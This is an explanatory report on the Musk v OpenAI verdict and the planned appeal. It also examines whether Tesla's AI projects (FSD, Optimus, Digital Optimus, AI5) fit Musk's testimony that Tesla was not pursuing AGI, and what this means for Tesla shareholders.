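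The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of Monday 18 May. The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), and the ones about timing came first because they could make the rest unnecessary. Meanwhile, Gonzalez Rogers had started the second phase of the trial, on remedies, without the jury. Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say the jurors had finished. They had taken less than two hours, and all nine agreed that Musk had sued too late.

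The verdict was only advisory because judges have traditionally decided claims about trusts and improper gains. A federal judge who uses an advisory jury for such claims must still make her own findings. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately and dismissed the claims in court, saying a brief written ruling would follow. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said (Michigan Public, 2026), adding that substantial evidence supported it.

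Microsoft won too, but reporters disagree on how. Daily Journal says the jury found that the claim against Microsoft was also filed too late, while Law360 says the jurors didn't need to decide it. The judge had told them that clearing OpenAI would clear Microsoft as well.

### What the jurors found, and what each side made of it

The jurors gave no reasons. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing the New York Times, says they found that Musk was aware of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) is safer, saying only that he had enough information years earlier. To reject the charitable trust claim, the jurors had to find that he knew or should have known of it before August 2021. They could have based that finding on the 2018 term sheet, the 2019 for-profit arm,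 the 2020 tweet or either of the first two Microsoft investments.

Savitt went too far when he told reporters that the decision was substantive, not technical, and that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The jurors did reject Musk's argument that he had filed his claims in time, an important part of his case, but they didn't have to think he was lying. They could have believed that he noticed nothing wrong until late 2022 and still decided that he should have noticed sooner.

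Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. But the jurors never found that they had stolen anything. They found that Musk had sued too late, which doesn't mean he would have won if he had sued on time.

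The speed of the verdict isn't good evidence of what the jurors thought about the rest of the case. Earlier in May, Gonzalez Rogers had said that the trial depended on whom the jurors were going to believe, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But on the deadline, they had dated emails, contracts and a tweet, so they could agree without deciding whether Musk or Altman was more honest.

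### What the court never decided

The largest unresolved question is whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust. Under the judge's instructions, a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create one, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Her example was a donation to a hospital for research on a particular disease. Musk said he gave for the safe development of open-source AI for humanity's benefit, while OpenAI said he was simply supporting OpenAI.

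The evidence on whether Musk attached a condition to his funding was mixed. His lawyers relied on a 2015 text in which he told Altman that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote back about a "pure play" nonprofit. The messages show what both men intended, but they are much weaker evidence than a signed condition would be. Brockman testified that he never heard Musk attach a condition, and Sam Teller said the same in a video deposition. Teller's testimony is more damaging because he had been Musk's chief of staff.

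The jury also made no finding on whether the 2023 deal or the equity of OpenAI's executives was improper, or on OpenAI's unclean hands defence. Gonzalez Rogers had come closest to commenting on the merits in January, when she wrote that Musk had identified "considerable evidence" that Microsoft actually knew of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. But she was deciding only whether he had enough evidence for a trial. In the same ruling she rejected his separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at his expense.

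The court also didn't decide anything about Tesla. The jurors had heard Musk deny that Tesla was pursuing AGI, and Brockman testify that in 2018 Musk planned for Tesla to pursue it in secret because, Musk said, its shareholders wouldn't like it. They didn't have to decide whether either man was telling the truth, so the verdict doesn't prove Musk's testimony about Tesla true or false.

### The appeal

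Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, arguing that the decision set a precedent for looting charities. That argument is weak because a jury's finding about what one donor knew in 2021 sets no precedent for other donors, although it gives them a practical reason to sue sooner.

Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing of Musk's claims was a question of fact. Appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves, but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when those are clearly wrong. Musk would probably do better to argue that she explained the deadline to the jury incorrectly, or that the 2023 deal was a new breach with its own deadline. If he won the appeal, the case would most likely go back to Oakland for a decision on the questions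 the jury skipped.

By early December 2026 there was no reported Ninth Circuit ruling in the case, but civil appeals there commonly take more than a year. The May reports establish that Musk intended to appeal, and The Decoder's headline, which said he was already appealing, was premature. In a separate lawsuit, xAI appealed to the same court in July against the dismissal of its claim that OpenAI had misappropriated its trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Winning that appeal would not revive Musk's claims about the charity.

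## What Tesla was building in April 2026 and has built since

The jury did not have to decide whether Musk's testimony about Tesla was true, but it can be checked against Tesla's work. In April 2026 the company's three main AI projects were Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Optimus robot, and Digital Optimus, an AI that operates a computer. Musk's remark to the jury about driving from A to B applied only to FSD.

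### How the driving software works

FSD turns video into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, called this "pixels in, controls out" on the July earnings call, according to a transcript from Tesla (2026). Older driving systems used separate programs to recognise objects, predict their movements and choose a path, with many hand-written rules. Since version 12, which reached customers in 2024, Tesla has used a neural network for all of these tasks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights.

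In simplified form, the software repeats this cycle many times a second:

1. Cameras around the car record video. Tesla doesn't use the laser sensors, radar or detailed maps that some competitors rely on.
2. The first part of the network, the vision encoder, converts the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers that reflects things like lane edges and nearby cars.
3. The rest of the network combines these numbers with the last few moments of video, the car's speed and the route.
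4. The network produces commands for steering and for acceleration or braking.
5. The car moves, the view changes and the cycle starts again.

Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) says version 14.3, launched in April, cut the processing delay by up to 20 percent. Even a short delay matters because a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about ten feet in a tenth of a second.

Tesla trains the network in data centres, and the car runs the trained network on an onboard computer called AI4. A system like this usually learns first by imitating human drivers. Engineers feed the network video from cars and records of what the drivers did, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's commands are close to the drivers' own. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their videos contain few examples of how to recover from it.

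In reinforcement learning, driving software tries different actions, typically in a simulated road scene. The training program scores the results and makes high-scoring actions more likely. Tesla improved this stage of training for version 14.3 so that its software would handle rare situations better. Tesla publishes few technical details, so its process may differ from this standard method.

The results were good enough for Tesla to run some taxis without supervision. Elluswamy said in July that they had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". That is too few miles to judge the risk of deadly crashes well, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. By the end of September the total was close to 2 million miles, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Private owners still had to watch the road. On the October earnings call, Tesla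 promised them unsupervised driving in 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

### Why good driving software isn't general

Even a perfect version of FSD would not be AGI. The network can only steer, accelerate and brake, so it can't write a letter or fold a shirt. It may have learned a lot about the world, such as that a child often follows a ball into the road, but only what helps it drive.

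The training method is much more general than the software it produces. Engineers can use it for a different job if they have suitable data and a way to score the results, and Tesla did this with both of its other projects. So Musk was right that driving software isn't AGI, but we can't infer from that what else Tesla was using its driving research for.

Musk had described Tesla's AI in much the same way six months before the trial. On the October 2025 earnings call, he said that xAI's Grok was aimed at AGI, while Tesla's models were roughly 5 to 10 percent of its size and focused on real-world AI, according to a summary by VectorShift (2025). This is some of the best support for his testimony, because his audience was investors, who would probably have preferred to hear that Tesla was building AGI too. But his lawsuit was already under way, so he also had a reason to distinguish Tesla's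 work from xAI's.

### How Tesla trains Optimus

A robot has to control arms, legs and fingers, and its jobs vary far more than a car's. Elluswamy said in July that Tesla planned to train Optimus first on recordings of its factory workers and internet videos of people doing tasks at work and at home. A dedicated team would then provide a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations to refine the model. Finally, the robots would improve by trial and error through reinforcement learning.

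According to Elluswamy, the Tesla team that produced the recent versions of FSD also works on Optimus, and the robot uses the same approach of turning pixels directly into controls. He expected that an owner would be able to ask Optimus for something and have it do the whole task, just as a driver types in an address and the car handles the trip.

The data carries over much less well. When a Tesla records someone driving, it also records exactly how far they turn the wheel, which is the command the network has to learn. A video of a worker tightening a bolt doesn't show how hard the worker is gripping it, or which signals would make a robot's motors do the same. Tesla gave Optimus a human shape partly to narrow this gap, and Elluswamy said practice would remove any "minor" differences that remained.

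In October, Musk told investors that Tesla would have to build a large number of robots just to collect enough training data, according to Stanciuc's *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (2026). He wanted 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise a wide range of tasks in an "Optimus Academy", and compared them to wobbly toddlers who learn by playing. Stanciuc also cites a Business Insider report that trainers at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, wore helmets with cameras to record tasks for the robots.

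If 10,000 robots in the Academy each practised for 20 hours a day, they would collect nearly 23 years of experience every day. But much of it could be useless. Elluswamy called the practice "self-play", a term that usually refers to a program playing a game against copies of itself. A game has a clear winner, but someone or something has to judge whether a robot has folded a shirt properly. Robots also break and can't practise faster than real time.

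Tesla also has to build the robots first. In April it was preparing a production line in Fremont for 1 million robots a year, and another in Texas with a long-term target of 10 million a year. By October it had installed most of the Fremont line and had recently started production, but Musk said it would take at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week. At that rate, one week's output would fill the Academy. Until then, slow production means slow data collection. Musk had warned in July that output would stay low for a long time at first because every part of the robot was new.

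### Why Optimus comes closer to general intelligence

Musk wants Optimus to be able to do a task after someone asks for it or shows it a video, without any programming. To clear a table in an unfamiliar house, the robot would have to understand the request, find the kitchen, guess which glasses people have finished with and notice if it was about to drop one. It couldn't practise every combination of house, object and instruction beforehand, so it would have to apply what it had learned to new situations. That ability is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

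A robot could do every job in a warehouse and still lack general intelligence if it couldn't prove a theorem or plan a company's budget. Some of Optimus's understanding could also come from Grok, which Musk already intended to use for the robot's voice recognition.

Musk said in July that "there is no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks" and predicted that Optimus would be the first. PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) also quotes him dismissing other companies' demonstrations as pre-programmed or remote-controlled. His dismissal was too sweeping, since Figure and Google DeepMind had both shown humanoid robots running on learned models in 2025.

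The prediction is very close to his 4 March post about AGI in humanoid form. The main difference is that, in his opening remarks on the July call, Musk talked about a robot that could do general tasks and didn't use the term AGI. He seems to have had the same goal for Optimus before and after the trial.

### Digital Optimus

Digital Optimus is harder to reconcile with Musk's testimony, because it has nothing to do with driving and doesn't need a robot. Kumaresan reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla And xAI Are Building ‘Digital Optimus’* (2026) that Musk described two parts working together when he announced it on 11 March. xAI's Grok does the slower reasoning and decides what needs doing. Tesla's part processes the last five seconds of screen video and of keyboard and mouse actions, then produces the next actions. Musk called these System 2 and System 1, terms from psychology for deliberate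 thought and quick instinct.

For example, if someone asked Digital Optimus to file an expense claim, Grok would work out the steps, such as finding the receipt and opening the right form, and Tesla's software would move the cursor, click and type. On the July call, Musk compared this to driving, with the screen in place of the road. Many AI agents that operate computers take a screenshot, choose an action, carry it out, and then take another screenshot. Tesla's software processes continuous video, so it can react to rapid changes.

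*马斯克：特斯拉AI在AI4芯片上可以打到暗黑破坏神折磨II了* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) describes a general agent that can use any computer software as a person would. It could run on the AI4 computer in a parked car, or on dedicated machines at Tesla's charging stations. Musk also plans "Megapods", large boxes that each hold many AI4 computers paired with ordinary ones. In March he said the AI4 hardware costs about $650, which helps explain why he wanted it to watch the screen constantly, with the much larger Grok used only for planning.

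Both companies do the research, but Tesla's share may have been larger in the spring. Days after the announcement, xAI had paused its own Macrohard work because the project's leader, Toby Pohlen, had left, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In its April update, Tesla called Digital Optimus "the next evolution of our AI development" and said it was working on "automating digital workloads". Electrek's description of Tesla as xAI's customer is fair for the reasoning, which comes from Grok, but it omits the part Tesla was developing itself.

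In that update, published the same month Musk told the jury that Tesla was pursuing real-world AI, Tesla told shareholders that it was also building Digital Optimus to "complement" its real-world AI. OpenAI already offered agents that operate a computer, so Digital Optimus also weakens Musk's claim that Tesla and OpenAI weren't directly competing. Musk could correctly reply that Tesla had no such product on sale, but he had announced the project himself seven weeks before he testified.

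Digital Optimus is also meant to help the physical robot. Musk said in July that Optimus would need to use computers, because it couldn't walk up to a touch screen "and not know what to do". If the two projects are combined as he hopes, the same machine could do both manual and office work.

### Tesla's spending and the AI5 chip

Tesla spent $8.5 billion on capital projects such as factories and computers in 2025. In March it planned to spend more than $20 billion in 2026, and by July it expected more than $25 billion.

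Tesla's actual spending rose more slowly. It spent $2.49 billion in the first quarter and said it more than doubled that in the second, which means at least $4.99 billion. In the third quarter it spent $4.73 billion, while analysts had expected about $7.5 billion, 苏 reports. If the second-quarter figure was close to $5 billion, Tesla would have to spend nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $25 billion for the year.

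These totals are a poor measure of how hard Tesla is pursuing AGI, because they also cover solar panel factories, robotaxis and ordinary car production. Research and development spending is a somewhat better measure. It was $2.76 billion in the third quarter, 69 percent more than a year earlier. In July, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, had said that the Semi truck, the Cybercab robotaxi, AI projects and preparations to produce Optimus were among the reasons for the rising costs. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) linked a 56 percent fall in operating income to higher spending on AI and Optimus.

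Tesla's plans for its next chip, AI5, show its priorities more clearly. AI5 is an inference processor, which runs finished AI models, and Tesla completed its design in April. In January, Musk had written that it would "make the cars almost perfect and greatly enhance Optimus." When someone asked him on X on 22 November when AI5 would reach new cars, he replied, "It's going to Optimus," and said cars would stay on AI4, which he said was enough for "superhuman driving". Faisal (2026) writes in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* that Tesla also intends to use AI5 in its training supercomputers.

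Tesla says one AI5 chip has about ten times the computing power of its predecessor. According to Faisal, it also has around 96 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with tens of billions of weights. A larger model can usually handle a wider range of tasks, which a robot needs far more than a car does. A larger model might also let Optimus reason more on its own without contacting Grok, though that is a guess. Samsung had begun trial production of the chip in Texas by late October, and Musk aims to put it into Optimus in about April 2027.

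Tesla may be keeping AI4 in its cars simply because the new chips will be scarce at first and switching would mean an expensive change to a product it already makes in large numbers. But if Musk is right that AI4 is good enough for driving, Tesla designed its most powerful chip mainly for work other than the self-driving he described in court.

### What Tesla Super Intelligence is

*머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026), a Korean report on Tesla's latest AI demonstration, uses the name "Tesla Super Intelligence." This is a new name for Tesla's existing AI group, although it sounds like a new laboratory set up to build something beyond AGI.

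President Donald Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and signed an order requiring federal agencies to use the new term in official material. The order didn't apply to private companies, but Musk chose to follow it. On 4 October, he said that SpaceXAI, as xAI was called by then, would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). By 9 October, the TeslaAI account on X had become TeslaSI (Imperatrice, 2026, *TeslaAI change de nom*).

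Elluswamy still leads Tesla Super Intelligence, which works on FSD, Optimus and Digital Optimus, as the group did before October. Tesla also started putting the new label on old hardware. IT之家's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026) found that owner's manuals now called the car's computer an "SI Computer", even in the Model Y's climate control instructions. The name is therefore no evidence that Tesla has started pursuing AGI or superintelligence, though it makes "Tesla is not pursuing AGI" an odd claim for Musk to repeat now.

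### The Groktimus demonstration

At the start of December, SpaceXSI's account on X livestreamed an AI called Groktimus playing the action game *Diablo IV*. The name combines Grok and Optimus, and the two companies' AI groups developed it together from Digital Optimus. According to the fullest report, *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026), a level 41 character also called Groktimus fought monsters alongside three human players on the Hard setting, completed an objective and returned to town for the reward.

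Elluswamy said that Groktimus used the same technology as FSD and Optimus to control a computer. It took in streaming video of the screen and produced mouse and keyboard actions, without reading the game's memory or using a special connection to it. Grok handled longer-term decisions, such as which abilities to develop. *Diablo IV* is a reasonable test of the part of the system that reacts to the screen, because a character can die while a slower agent is still analysing a screenshot.

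The system had been improving for some time. In October, Musk's side said it could get through half of the game's campaign and was also training on *Counter-Strike* and *League of Legends*. On 20 November, Musk wrote that Tesla's AI, running on an AI4 computer, could play at Torment II, a difficulty level meant for powerful late-game characters. The live demonstration used a much easier setting, but it was on the first day of a new season, when players usually start again with weak characters.

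Some viewers doubted that the AI was playing by itself. The stream showed the keyboard and mouse inputs, but this couldn't prove that they came from the model rather than a script or a person. henry reports that some Korean viewers thought they saw a human briefly take over. Musk had warned on 29 November that the stream might be embarrassing, which would be odd if he had planned to fake it, but an outside test would be much better evidence.

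Even if the AI did everything itself, the demonstration is weak evidence of general intelligence, because Tesla and SpaceX had been working on *Diablo* for at least two months. A more revealing test would be to give Groktimus an unfamiliar program, such as accounting software, and ask it to do a day's work. The demonstration does show that the companies can use Tesla's driving methods for something very different from driving. The next step, planned for 2027, is to have a physical Optimus sit at a computer and play.

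### Whether "not pursuing AGI" fits this work

Whether Musk's testimony fits depends on the definition of AGI, and on how much of the joint work with xAI counts as Tesla's.

| Meaning of AGI | Did "not pursuing" fit in April? | Does it fit in December? |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than the smartest human, Musk's usual meaning | Yes | Yes, for Tesla's own models |
| AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | Mostly, because xAI supplied the reasoning | Only if the joint work counts as xAI's |
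| A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Poorly | No |

Musk has the best case under his own definition, because none of Tesla's projects needs a machine cleverer than Einstein.

Digital Optimus came closer to the second definition. Software that can use any program as well as a person could do a great deal of intellectual work, so the project was at least a step toward AGI in that sense. In April, Tesla could fairly say that it was building the part that carried out actions while xAI built the part that reasoned. By December, the two groups were presenting a joint system under one name, and foreign coverage was connecting it with talk of a merger between Tesla and SpaceX, as 함 noted.

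Musk's testimony is hardest to defend under the third definition, which is OpenAI's own. Tesla wanted to make millions of robots a year that could do whatever manual job someone asked, and it was working on software to automate office jobs. Manual and office jobs together make up most paid work. Musk also expected Optimus to have "superhuman dexterity", so he was aiming to do more than match people. Tesla was nowhere near any of this in April and still isn't, but a company can pursue a goal it is far from reaching.

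Musk could answer that many robotics companies want to build a general-purpose robot and few would call it AGI. That is a reasonable view of Optimus alone, but less so when Tesla also plans for the robot to use computers. Tesla had announced all of these goals before he testified. The main changes since then are that it has started making the robots, set aside its best chip for them and publicly shown an early version of the computer-use software.

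## What the statement means for Tesla's shareholders

Musk's testimony matters to Tesla's shareholders because they have paid mostly for AI that the company has barely begun to sell. Tesla was worth about $1.5 trillion in March 2026, nearly 16 times its 2025 revenue, while most large carmakers are worth less than one year's revenue.

### Why the share price depends on AI

Musk has promised that Optimus will one day make up 80 percent of Tesla's value, but the company still makes its money by selling cars, according to *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Partly because of such promises, Tesla's shares closed at a record $481 in December 2025, about twice their price that March. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, thought the company could be worth $2 trillion within a year, or even $3 trillion by the end of 2026, as it began to produce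 robots and driverless cars in volume.

None of this strictly requires AGI. Tesla could earn large profits from a robot that did a few dozen factory jobs well. But a robot that could learn almost any job would have a far larger market, and investors counting on that robot need Tesla, or a partner, to develop something close to general intelligence.

Tesla's own accounts are much more cautious. Musk's 2025 pay award gives him shares for meeting targets that include a million robots and a million robotaxis. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) judged that only one operational target, delivering 20 million vehicles, would probably be met during the award's ten-year term.

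Coverage of the trial doesn't appear to have linked any move in Tesla's share price to the testimony. Electrek argued that Musk had admitted under oath that Tesla's AI promises weren't real, but didn't report a fall in the shares. A small move would be hard to interpret because Tesla had held its quarterly earnings call six days earlier. Musk had also told investors much the same thing on the October 2025 earnings call.

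### The derivative suits of 2024

Some shareholders had already sued Musk over how he divided AI work between Tesla and xAI. These were derivative suits, which shareholders bring on their company's behalf. Any damages normally go to the company, so the shareholders who sue benefit only through the value of their shares.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) describes three suits filed within three weeks. The first, by the investor Michael Perry, alleged insider trading. The other two concerned xAI. The Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island filed one on 10 June 2024, and the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund filed the other on 13 June with the individual investors Daniel Hazen and Michael Giampietro.

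Both funds accused Musk of breaching his duties to Tesla by founding xAI and hiring Tesla's employees to work there. The Cleveland fund also accused him of using Tesla's data to develop xAI's software and hardware, and of diverting microchips from Tesla to X and xAI. Electrek put the number of diverted chips in the thousands. The Cleveland fund counted at least 11 employees who had left Tesla for xAI, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. Both funds also sued Tesla's directors for failing to supervise Musk.

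The Cleveland fund's complaint said that Musk and Tesla had presented the company as "above all else, an AI company", Quartz reported. If that was true, Musk's new AI company competed with Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) quotes the complaint as calling it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start such a company and move talent and resources to it with his board's approval.

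In April 2025, Musk and the directors asked the court to dismiss the suits. They argued that the shareholders had not shown that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). They also pointed to Tesla's "astronomical returns". That is a poor answer, because a company can do very well and still lose something valuable to its chief executive. Musk gave a better answer about the chips in June 2024, when he wrote on X that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

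The court never ruled on these arguments. In April 2024 Tesla had announced a plan to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas and make Texas the only place where shareholders could bring derivative suits. Holders of 63 percent of its shares approved the plan on 13 June, later on the day the Cleveland fund sued. On 13 April 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced the new rule and dismissed all three suits. She had received the cases less than two weeks earlier from Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, whom lawyers for Musk and Tesla had accused of bias. McCormick chose the new judge by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026).

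Electrek wrote in May that the joint xAI and Tesla projects gave the shareholders exactly the evidence they needed, but didn't mention that the judge had dismissed their suits. The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

If the appeal fails, the shareholders can try again in Texas, which has made such cases "far harder to bring", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). Texas law lets a company block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent of its stock, and Tesla adopted that limit in 2025. Three percent of Tesla is about 112 million shares, worth roughly $45 billion at the March 2026 price. Unless a Texas court decides that the limit doesn't apply to older claims,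 very few investors apart from Musk and the largest fund managers could sue.

### Whether Musk took an opportunity that belonged to Tesla

Neither side appears to have cited Musk's testimony in the derivative suits. The judge had dismissed them 16 days before Musk testified, and the appeal is about where shareholders can sue. Any view of how the testimony would affect their claims is therefore an inference from Delaware law. Tesla concedes that Delaware law would govern claims about events before its move to Texas, even if shareholders sued there.

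Under the corporate opportunity rule, a director or officer may not take for himself a business opportunity that belongs to his company. The classic case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth, the president of a candy company called Loft, acquired the Pepsi-Cola formula and trademark through a company of his own, then built up the business with Loft's money, factory and staff. The Delaware courts made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. In *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court restated the rule as four questions:

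- Could the company afford to pursue the opportunity?
- Was the opportunity in its line of business?
- Did the company have an interest in the opportunity, or a reasonable expectation of getting it?
- Did taking the opportunity put the executive in conflict with his duties to the company?

Courts weigh the answers together, and no single one decides the case.

Tesla could have afforded to start an AI laboratory. It had more than $20 billion in cash and short-term investments in early 2023, when Musk founded xAI, and xAI raised $6 billion in a funding round the following year.

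Musk's lawyers can argue that chatbots aren't in a carmaker's line of business, but the shareholders have a good response. *Guth* defined "line of business" broadly, to include work that a company has the knowledge and ability to do and that fits its "aspirations for expansion". In early 2018, Musk wanted Tesla to pay for a race to AGI. In August 2023, five months after founding xAI, he wrote that Tesla might have figured out some aspects of AGI.

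Shareholders would have more trouble showing that Tesla had an interest in xAI or expected to get it. Musk started a new company rather than taking an existing product, as Guth did, and nobody had offered Tesla an AI laboratory. In *Broz*, a director won partly because his company had been selling off cellular licences like the one he bought, so it had little use for another. Musk could similarly use "Tesla is not pursuing AGI" to argue that Tesla had little use for xAI.

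That defence has two problems. A court would look at what Tesla was doing and planning in 2023, but Musk was describing Tesla in April 2026. The court would also ask why Tesla wasn't pursuing AGI. If Musk had moved that work to xAI, his defence would rely on the result of the conduct the shareholders are complaining about. His threat in January 2024 to build AI products outside Tesla unless he got more control suggests that he was deciding where the work went.

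Musk's prediction on cross-examination that Tesla would eventually make AGI may also hurt him, because it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the company has no interest in the field.

The conflict with Musk's duties to Tesla is the easiest part for the shareholders to prove, because xAI and Tesla wanted some of the same engineers and chips. Musk would have had good protection if he had first offered the idea for xAI to Tesla's board and the directors had turned it down.

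The claims about chips, staff and data don't depend on this rule. A chief executive can't use his company's property to build his own business, whether or not the two compete, so the testimony doesn't help Musk on those claims. It probably helps him a little on the opportunity claim. The emails from 2018, which became public because he sued OpenAI, may help the shareholders more.

### Whether investors could sue over the March posts

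An investor who bought Tesla shares because of Musk's posts about AGI would need to bring a different kind of claim, one for securities fraud. The investor would have to prove that Musk knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that the statement caused a loss.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts extra protection. Companies and their executives aren't liable for a forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Recklessness isn't enough. Tesla has already benefited from this law. It missed its goal of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but the Ninth Circuit held that the goal was "unquestionably" a forward-looking statement with ample warnings, as Teslarati reported.

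Musk's 4 March post had no warnings, so an investor would have to prove Musk knew that Tesla would not be one of the companies to make AGI. That is close to impossible to prove when the prediction has no date. Musk's testimony that Tesla would probably make AGI eventually is also evidence that he believed the prediction.

The law doesn't protect false statements about the present in this way. Davis Polk (2026) describes a February ruling on the toy company Funko, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected claims over forecasts and vague optimism. But it allowed claims over warnings that presented certain problems as mere risks when they had already happened. Some of Musk's other statements about AGI are closer to claims about the present:

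| Statement | What it is about | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023: Tesla "is building" a "mini AGI" for FSD | The present | Not protected as a forecast, but perhaps too vague to support a claim |
| 4 March 2026: Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI" | The future | Protected unless Musk knew it was false |
| 11 March 2026: Musk reportedly recruits for "real-world AGI" at Tesla | The present, by implication | The riskiest for Musk, if the reported wording is right and Tesla had no such work |

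Lawyers call a boast "puffery" if it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and courts dismiss claims based on puffery. AGI has no agreed definition, so Musk could defend all three statements as puffery.

Even if a court found one of the statements false, investors would still have to show a loss, usually by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. There is no reported fall after Musk testified.

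Investors are suing over AI claims more often. Cooley (2026), a law firm, counted seven such cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. But investors have struggled in suits against Tesla. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Musk's statements about self-driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). The judges read his safety claims as comparing a driver who used the technology with one who didn't. Another proposed class action, filed in Texas in August 2025, accuses Tesla and Musk of misrepresenting how well Autopilot, FSD and Robotaxi work. The proposed class includes people who bought shares up to 22 June 2025, so the suit doesn't cover the March posts.

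### Tesla's stake in xAI and SpaceX

Tesla's shareholders do own a little of Musk's AGI project. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI on 28 January 2026. Five days later SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Tesla's stake became a stake in SpaceX. At those prices, $2 billion was about 0.8 percent of xAI, or 0.16 percent of the combined company.

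For the shareholders who sued, Musk's testimony means that Tesla paid $2 billion for a tiny stake in a business they say he should have built inside Tesla. Musk could reply that the stake lets Tesla benefit from AGI research without paying for all of it.

Owning a small part of SpaceX, another Musk company, has already had a large effect on Tesla's results. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla recorded an unrealised gain of $1.0 billion on its SpaceX shares, more than twice its operating income of $398 million.

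The companies also trade with each other. xAI bought $430 million of Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries, in 2025, according to Electrek. In the first quarter of 2026, Tesla sold SpaceX another $87 million of them, which cost Tesla $65 million to supply.

### The proposed merger with SpaceX

If Tesla and SpaceX merged, Tesla's shareholders would own part of both, so it would matter much less to them which company was pursuing AGI. On 20 October 2026, Musk told financial analysts that special committees at the two companies were considering a merger and that he thought it would be a good idea (Slashdot, *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Being Considered*, 2026). Together the companies were worth roughly $3.5 trillion. Musk argued that a merger would let them work more closely on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, 2026).

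*Talks on possible merger between Tesla and SpaceX make progress* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 13 November, citing Bloomberg, that the companies could announce a merger agreement as early as December, or in early 2027. They had not announced one by early December.

*Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Musk said he couldn't take part in the talks and called them "an odd kabuki dance". He owns a much larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he would gain from merger terms that favoured SpaceX.

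Those terms would depend on what the committees thought each company was worth. Tesla's shareholders would get about 43 percent of the merged company if Tesla accounted for $1.5 trillion of the $3.5 trillion, but about 34 percent if it accounted for only $1.2 trillion. SpaceX's committee could quote Musk's testimony to argue that Tesla has no AGI programme worth paying for, and Tesla's committee could point to Optimus and Digital Optimus.

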